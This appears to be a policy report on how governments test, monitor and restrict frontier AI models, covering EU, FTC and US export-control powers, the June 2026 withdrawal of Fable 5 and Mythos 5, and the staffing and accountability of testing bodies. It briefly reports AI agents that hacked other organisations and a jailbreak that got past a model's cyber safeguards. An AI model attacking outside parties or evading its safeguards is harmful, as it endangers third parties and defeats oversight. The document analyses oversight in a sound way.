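In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The accident helped persuade American authorities to set up NASA's reporting system.

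AI developers could end up in TWA's position, because SB 53 doesn't provide for warning other developers that might have the same problem. LawAI proposes letting the state send those developers confidential alerts and publish anonymous findings as soon as they are useful, instead of only in an annual report. The EU's AI Act allows officials to share some confidential information with American regulators, so a report to the EU could also help California.

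Companies can be franker in confidence, and publishing a weakness before it is repaired would help criminals. These are good reasons to delay publication, but they don't justify permanent secrecy, because other organisations need to know what went wrong and the public needs to be able to judge how officials responded. In the Medicare case, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Their own delays, including the nine days before the news reached the AI Safety Institute, became public only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

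## Acting on what monitoring finds

When a test or an incident report suggests that a model is dangerous, officials' responses can range from asking the developer a question to forcing the model off the market. CAISI and UK AISI, which find many of the problems, can only take the mildest steps.

### Responses from mildest to strongest

| Response | Who can do it today | What the authority must show first |
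|---|---|---|
| Question the developer | Any public body can ask; the EU AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel an answer | The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose; the FTC must be investigating a possible violation |
| Warn the public | CAISI, UK AISI and most other public bodies | Nothing, though secrecy rules may limit the details |
| Require safeguards | European Commission | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU |
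| Require safeguards | FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice, unless the company settles |
| Narrow or suspend a release | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
| Narrow or suspend a release | US Commerce Department, through export licences | A national security risk that export law covers |
| Withdraw a model permanently | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
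| Fine the developer | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act |
| Fine the developer | California's attorney general and, from January 2027, New York's | A violation of the state's law, in court |

Asking the developer a question takes little effort and may reveal that the test was wrong. A public warning helps people protect themselves even if the developer does nothing. For example, CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. But criminals can also learn from a detailed warning which model to use.

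The state fines are small for large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The AI Office can start by requesting documents. If these don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

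The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding, which could settle many cases without a ban.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must let the company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

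The first cases under the EU AI Act may concern the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. The AI Office questioned both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In early December the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A decision on formal proceedings may be delayed until January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

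The Commission has taken about five months to get from the first incidents to a possible formal case. That is reasonable for deciding on a fine, but much too slow for stopping an attack. Nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission could restrict a model in an emergency.

### The FTC and consumer protection law

The FTC can act without an AI-specific law because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits.

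The federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices gives the FTC a way to hold a developer to its published safety policy. If a company told customers that it closely supervised its agents and it didn't, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive. The law is harder to apply to an agent's attack on another organisation if the company never misled its own customers.

After issuing its subpoenas, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

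The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general law. It can seek an order requiring the company to change its practices, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such an order can apply to the model itself. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

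The US Commerce Department took the strongest action so far, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for cyber defence. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

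On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter that required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw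 the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic replied that the technique was a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of a model's safeguards, and revealed only minor software flaws. It said no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

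If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but officials haven't published evidence against it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the body responsible for such evaluations. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of this period.

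### The legal basis for the withdrawal

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send one without public consultation. Kessler said they also don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

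Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote use of software wasn't an export. The second ground concerns certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

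The department could argue that remote access amounts to an export because foreign companies can train their own models on a frontier model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The regulations don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, a model's answers shouldn't count as exports just because someone could use them to copy the model. This is a strong argument against the ban on foreign users inside the country.

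Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may no longer have a reason to decide the question.

### The conditions for restoring the models

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

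DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

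Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These promises will help officials monitor later models, but they did not fix Fable 5. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly described the goal as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could try to match the new filter, but it could not know whether its own model met that broader condition.

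### The limits on GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed to limit access to it without being ordered to. Two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An Axios source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

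The limited release began on 26 June. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web (2026) cited. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The limits were still less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5, since nobody lost a model they had begun to rely on.

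### The argument that this became licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created an unofficial licensing system. He writes that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public gets a model. He also argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, other developers could take any request as a threat. He returned to the subject in October 2026 in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*.

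Conner's main worry is that, because the framework is secret, a president could abuse it by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Ball also called the system involuntary licensing. He thought even officials didn't know what a developer had to do to get approval, so they would keep refusing until someone wrote a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since the public had both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. His argument that each week of delay is expensive is stronger, because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. He also argued that companies need large-scale public use to improve their safeguards. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, which gave him a personal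 interest in the argument.

The White House denies that AI companies need government permission for a release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios about GPT-5.6, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official pointed to the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory licensing.

The order creates no licence, as the administration says, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. After that warning, a developer of a model like Fable 5 would have good reason to treat a request as mandatory. The unofficial system also lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

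One problem is that American officials have few options between a request and an emergency export control. An article in War on the Rocks made this point in calling for proportionate remedies. An official who could have required a better filter within ten days, for example, might not have needed to cut off access to the whole model.

### A worked example of a decision to delay

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is:

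18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5%

A developer who insists that its flagged model is safe will therefore usually be right. Officials may still be right to delay it. Suppose that a delay costs $200 million and would avert a $50 billion harm if the model is dangerous. The delay pays if the chance of danger is above:

$200 million / $50 billion = 0.4%

A model that fails the test has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, almost 40 times the level needed to justify a delay. Only two of the 884 models that pass are dangerous, or about 0.23%, so officials should let all 884 go ahead. Without a test, officials would know only that 2% of all models are dangerous, which is high enough to justify delaying every model. In this example, the test is useful mainly because it lets most models avoid a delay.

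Permanently withdrawing a model would require stronger evidence. If withdrawal cost $10 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 20%, so a single failed test wouldn't justify it. Officials could use a delay to run a second test. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, a model that failed both would be dangerous about 62% of the time, which would justify withdrawal. In practice, two similar tests would probably share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

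Officials should usually start with steps they can reverse, because these require less certainty and give them time to learn more. With an open-weight model, they have to take those steps before the developer publishes the weights.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance needed for a delay to pay | Does a delay pay? |
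|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Delay averts the harm one time in 10 | 15.5% | 4% | Yes |
| Delay averts the harm one time in 100 | 15.5% | 40% | No |
| The harm is $1 billion | 15.5% | 20% | No |
| Only 1 in 5,000 models is dangerous | 0.18% | 0.4% | No |

Nobody knows most of these inputs. Researchers have no agreed list of dangerous models, so they can't measure how common such models are or how often a test misses one. The size of the harm is a guess. Developers can estimate the sales they would lose to a delay, but a delay also allows attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model.

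The chance that a delay averts the harm may matter most. It is high if the developer can repair the problem in time, but close to zero if attackers can do the same damage with another model, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. The example shows that officials don't need to be nearly certain before they order a delay with few drawbacks, but it can't show whether the June withdrawal was justified.

### American legal limits on a power to block

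A president can't create mandatory licensing by executive order alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that licensing would require a new act of Congress or an existing law that plausibly allows it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited another broad use of presidential power when it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, according to Hunton's *Special Analysis*. The justices disagreed about the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive takes some especially important actions, so it is hard to predict how strictly they would read an export law that officials used to control AI releases. Congress could remove most of this doubt by granting the power explicitly.

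A new law would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that restricting the release of an open model, or access to a model through a programming interface, would be a prior restraint. It says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a limit on sharing weights would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing research. A law aimed at a model's ability to attack computers would probably also be easier to defend than one that let officials consider the opinions a model expresses.

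Officials' motives and procedures can also make a government action unlawful. In August 2026 Anthropic won a separate case over the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk and bar defence contractors from doing business with it. The company had refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court also found that officials should have given the company a chance to respond first, and had shown no urgency that would excuse their failure to do so.

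That case concerned government contracts, but similar objections could arise if officials blocked a model's release. The government justified its three actions with only a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of them. An agency that wants its decision to survive in court should record its technical reasons before acting and, unless the danger is urgent, let the developer answer them.

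## Building a capable public body and keeping it accountable

Officials can give sound technical reasons for restricting a model only if somebody in government understands it. In spring 2026 the American government was short of such people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how officials reacted to Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs at short notice. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it.

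### What the work requires

A testing body needs people who can attack software as well as write it, and specialists in fields such as biology. It needs enough computing power to run models at their full capability, and networks secure enough to hold an unreleased model. It also needs reliable funding from year to year and a legal right to information, which the EU AI Office has and CAISI lacks.

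CAISI's funding is small and partly temporary. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP therefore estimates CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million.

| Budget | Dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | ABC News |
| CAISI's 2026 budget, including the loan | About $15 million | IFP |
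| A "limited" CAISI that runs basic tests | $26 million | IFP's estimate |
| The President's request for CAISI in 2027 | $27 million | NIST |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | ABC News, which put CAISI's budget at an eighth of it |
| An "equipped" CAISI that does all its assigned work | $84 million | IFP's estimate |
| US spending at Britain's share of the government budget | $850 million | IFP |

Even the smallest companies that legislators have in mind spend far more than CAISI's appropriation. Americans for Responsible Innovation would define frontier developers as companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training models, ten times that amount.

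According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the 2027 request would add 34 posts, including two for specialists in attacking computer systems. But officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. CAISI would also have to grow while NIST shrinks. The House proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes in 2027, down from $844 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

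### Where the money would go

Most of IFP's $84 million would pay for people. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power:

staff costs × 1.10 × 1.18 = $84 million

Staff costs therefore come to about $65 million, enough for roughly 185 people, and computing power to less than $6 million.

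That may be too little computing power. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated company network use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Running this one test on one model 3,000 times, the number needed to show that a failure happens in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, would cost $3 million, more than half the year's computing budget.

IFP also expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates, and suggests that a testing body can move its engineers to other work once it has built the first set. UK AISI's experience suggests otherwise, since Mythos Preview solved all of UK AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. If tests become too easy that quickly, the testing body will need to keep its engineers building new ones.

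### In-house staff, contractors or certified evaluators

A government can test models with its own staff, pay contractors, or certify private evaluators that the developers then hire.

Permanent staff can apply what they learn from one model to the next, and their income doesn't depend on any developer, but they are slow to recruit. Contractors can start sooner and may already have secure buildings, but much of their knowledge leaves when the contract ends. Certified evaluators cost taxpayers the least and could cover more models, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. The government could fix this by assigning evaluators itself and charging developers a fee, though it would then need staff to manage the system.

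Governments mix these methods. Of the $16 million increase that NIST requested, about $5 million would go to pay and benefits and about the same amount to research contracts and other outside services. UK AISI does its own research and has more than £15 million in grant funding, according to AISI.

However much a government relies on contractors, it needs enough skilled employees to repeat an important test themselves. Without those employees, it can't tell a good contractor report from a bad one.

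### How a monitoring body can go wrong

| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on developers | Officials soften criticism to keep their access | Public funding and a legal right to test | More tax money, and perhaps less willing cooperation |
| Loss of staff to developers | Evaluators join companies whose models they have just tested | Better pay and a paid waiting period | About $98,000 per person for a year on half pay |
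| Political direction | Directors leave suddenly, or reports stop without explanation | A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish | Politicians find it harder to remove a bad director |
| Leaks | Test results or company secrets reach competitors | Clearances, secure rooms and access logs | Slower hiring and fewer outside checks |
| Surveillance | Officials ask for users' conversations when totals would do | A legal limit on how they use their access, and an outside inspector | Officials may miss some real threats |
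| Favouritism | Similar companies get different treatment | Published criteria and written reasons | Slower decisions, and companies that tailor applications to the criteria |

### Dependence on the companies

CAISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it may come to need their resources too. When the government restored Anthropic's models, the company promised computing power for government research. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI may expect no favours in return and simply prefer a competent tester to officials who act on poor information. But a testing body whose budget depends on lobbying by the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy.

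One of IFP's own proposals could make this worse. IFP wants Congress to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could support CAISI's partnerships and fellowships. Taxpayers would still fund the core work, but a developer could end up paying for a fellow who tests its models. The foundation could refuse money from frontier developers, though it would then raise less.

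Career prospects can also make evaluators dependent on developers, since an evaluator who expects to double her salary at a developer next year may be reluctant to annoy it. NIST planned to pay the new scientists and engineers $143,913 or $169,279 a year, which is 26% or 13% below the $195,200 that IFP considers a reasonable midpoint for technical staff. IFP would pay senior researchers more.

A waiting period before staff can join a developer would help, but it would also put off applicants who see the job as a step in their careers. If 15 people left each year and each was paid half of IFP's midpoint salary for the next year, the cost would be about $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's appropriation. It's much cheaper to require evaluators to disclose job offers and hand the work to a colleague, as METR did when one of its researchers received an offer from Anthropic.

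### Political direction at CAISI

CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

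That is a reasonable aim, because a test result is of little use if the people deciding on a release don't see it. Supporters also told ABC News that a closer link might bring the center more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials might change or play down its findings to suit the technology industry.

The White House could get test results quickly without managing the people who produce them. If career staff at NIST measured a model's capabilities and political appointees decided how to respond, a later investigator could at least compare the measurements with the decision. That comparison is harder if the same officials control both.

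Political aims can also affect what the center measures. NIST asked for $5 million to research and publish evaluations of frontier models while promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values". Testers will find it much harder to agree on whether a model protects American values than on whether it broke into a network.

### The reported order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the account of several unnamed people familiar with the matter.

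If there was such an order, it had exceptions, because CAISI and UK AISI published their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped.

In its budget request to Congress, NIST had instead set a target of eight published evaluation reports in 2027 if CAISI got the extra money, and four if it didn't. Congress can therefore check whether the target was met by counting the reports.

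Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers. He said CAISI had published its work on DeepSeek's security flaws so that developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also acknowledged that the government had serious security concerns, including the theft of American technology and attempts by foreign states to corrupt the data that models learn from.

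### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some testing secret. If the NSA builds a test from its own hacking methods, publishing the test would reveal them. Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may score well because it has seen the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Confidentiality can also make companies more open about their weaknesses, as it does with incident reports.

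These arguments apply to test materials, exact thresholds and unrepaired flaws, but they don't explain why the government can't say which companies take part in its voluntary framework or what legal authority it relies on.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Hardly anyone outside the process could point out that the NSA had set its threshold too low, which would delay harmless models, or too high, which would let dangerous ones escape review.

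### A second opinion on the NSA's decisions

The NSA's director has the main say in setting the standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in another set of experts without making the tests public. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, but government agencies would still make the final decision. Federal agencies already buy cloud computing under a similar system, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

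These centres don't depend on developers for funding, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The proposal deals better with pressure from companies than from the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and pay for much of their work. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that it was wrong. The extra step could also use up much of a 30-day review. It would take less work for the centres to recheck a random sample of past decisions. This would not delay releases, but it would catch errors only afterwards.

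Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the public does. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. A small utility could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over for a better-connected company. Publishing the criteria would reduce favouritism more than adding a second technical assessor would, without revealing how the NSA tests models.

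### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit watchdog, requested the framework in August 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. On 1 September it sued four government offices, including the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director's office.

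Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains the group's fear that officials could favour some companies and punish others. The fear has some basis, since a federal court had found in August that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Executive Order 14409 called for the framework, so Allen goes too far in writing that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". But an executive order isn't a law passed by Congress, and the government hasn't said which law, if any, supports the framework's details.

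The first release came within two weeks, and nearly all of its 132 pages were blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Readers could learn little from the first page except that Kratsios and another White House technology official had taken part in the discussion. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

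The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The National Cyber Director's office gave the refusal in a letter, and the framework was still secret in early November.

The court could still help without publishing anything sensitive. In a case like this, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the law allows the government to keep them secret. This takes time, though, and meanwhile developers have to decide whether to submit their models.

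### Who gets consulted

In May, early reports on the White House's planned new approach to AI oversight described a working group made up only of government and industry representatives. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that this left out independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI affects. It warned that the arrangement could formalise cooperation with "the very companies being evaluated".

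Later events largely support the complaint. Developers commented on a draft of the framework, while the public has not seen even the final version.

Outsiders may have little to add to a classified hacking test, but they could help decide, for example, which dangers to test for first and who counts as a trusted partner. A union may hear about a harmful workplace system before any federal agency does. Data & Society also argued that testing frontier models in a laboratory is not enough, citing CAISI's own paper on monitoring after release.

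A public consultation on the unclassified parts would take some weeks and staff time. The European Commission held one on its guidelines for general-purpose models and changed a threshold as a result. For the classified parts, the government could give security clearances to a few independent experts, though that would be slower and each extra reader would add some risk of a leak. Small organisations might also need payment to take part, since they can't spare employees for months as a large developer can.

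### Leaks and surveillance

A testing body holds unreleased models and knows how to get around their safeguards, so spies and criminals have good reason to attack it. Officials can limit the damage from a breach by testing on the developer's computers and never holding the weights. But the developer could then watch the tests and learn what officials are looking for. High-security government facilities avoid that problem, but they are expensive to build and their staff wait a long time for security clearances.

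The NSA's role raises a different problem because the agency both protects American computer networks and spies on foreign ones. If it found a new software flaw while testing a model, its spies might want to exploit the flaw instead of having the software's maker repair it. And if officials obtained users' conversations to study misuse, intelligence or police agencies might want to search them for other purposes.

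The simplest protection is to keep user data out of model testing. The law could also require officials to report software flaws found in testing to the software's maker by a fixed deadline, unless someone outside the testing team approved a delay. An inspector with access to the logs could check that officials follow both rules. These rules would sometimes stop officials from following up on a real threat, so the law would need an emergency exception, with a later review of each use.

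### What could be published without helping attackers

Much of the framework concerns procedure, which is of little use to a hacker. The government could divide the material roughly like this:

| Material | When to publish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, participating companies, time limits and criteria for trusted partners | Now | They show how officials use their power and reveal no method of attack |
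| A description of the threshold in words | Now | Developers need to know roughly which models count |
| Number of models reviewed, length of each review and changes requested | Every year | Outsiders could spot delays and uneven treatment |
| A model's overall test scores | At general release | By then anyone can test the model, and defenders need the warning |
| Details of a flaw or a way around safeguards | After the repair | Earlier publication would help attackers |
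| Test tasks, exact thresholds and NSA methods | Only after officials retire them | Publication could ruin the tests or expose the methods |

The threshold could be, for example, "able to take over a small, undefended company network without human help". Developers could compare their own results with this threshold, but they couldn't train a model to pass a test they had never seen.

Britain already publishes scores like those in the table. UK AISI did so for Mythos Preview even when only selected partners could use it. A criminal could learn from the results that the model was worth stealing, but not how to break into anything. Companies with weak defences learned that they had to improve them.

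## How much public oversight is needed now

Most people in this debate want governments to know more about frontier models. They disagree about who should check the developers and whether anyone except the developer should be able to stop a release. Several of the best-known proposals come from companies that would be subject to them.

### Existing law and confidential records

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the least new oversight. Since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he has argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that courts and existing agencies should deal with any harm afterwards. For AI, he prefers voluntary standards to a new regulator.

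This approach depends on companies fearing lawsuits, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is also wary of new regulators, conceded this point in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025. He said that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the developer without getting full compensation. A company worth $1 trillion therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 trillion harm than a $1 trillion one.

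In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former chief scientist of the oil company BP, has similar doubts about regulation but recommends a new legal duty. He opposes pre-release approval, but would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. That body could also require safeguards, as a bank examiner can. He warns that such duties often become paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

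Koonin would go no further because he thinks governments can't verify what the rest of the world is training. Satellites can spot a uranium enrichment plant, but a 70-billion-parameter model in a rented data centre looks like a weather forecast. His example is a fairly small model, though. With 15 trillion training tokens, the European Commission's formula gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

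That amount of compute is below the EU's threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one. On the Commission's assumptions, a training run at the American threshold would use about 28,000 H100 chips for 12 weeks, which is much harder to hide from a government that can question data centre owners. Koonin's argument is stronger for foreign governments that don't want to be checked, and for cheaper models that later match today's best.

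### Audits against a company's own rules

Winter and Bullock, who proposed "radical optionality", would add disclosure requirements and spend heavily on expert staff, but would wait to restrict models until officials know more. Ball would put more of the expertise outside government. In June 2026, he proposed in Hyperdimensional that private auditors check whether large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, and how they govern AI that does AI research. The government would license the auditors, and could either require certification or encourage it by buying only from certified companies or protecting them from some lawsuits.

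Ball thinks private auditors could pay more than the civil service, buy computing power faster and invent new methods, such as continuous audits by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an American agency. He was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of auditing.

Ball accepts that a company with weak rules could pass such an audit, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that developers are best placed to write a decent one. Auditors could compare practices across companies and gradually develop a common standard, which seems a reasonable way to start.

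### Federal testing without a power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once it has enough skilled staff, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. A developer that ignored a serious warning would therefore have to justify its decision to customers and perhaps, later, to a court.

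CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has one team, and each evaluation takes the full 30 days that the law allows. If three companies submitted models on the same day, two of them could release models that CAISI hasn't tested. The deadline protects companies from delays, but it also gives them less reason to want CAISI to have enough staff.

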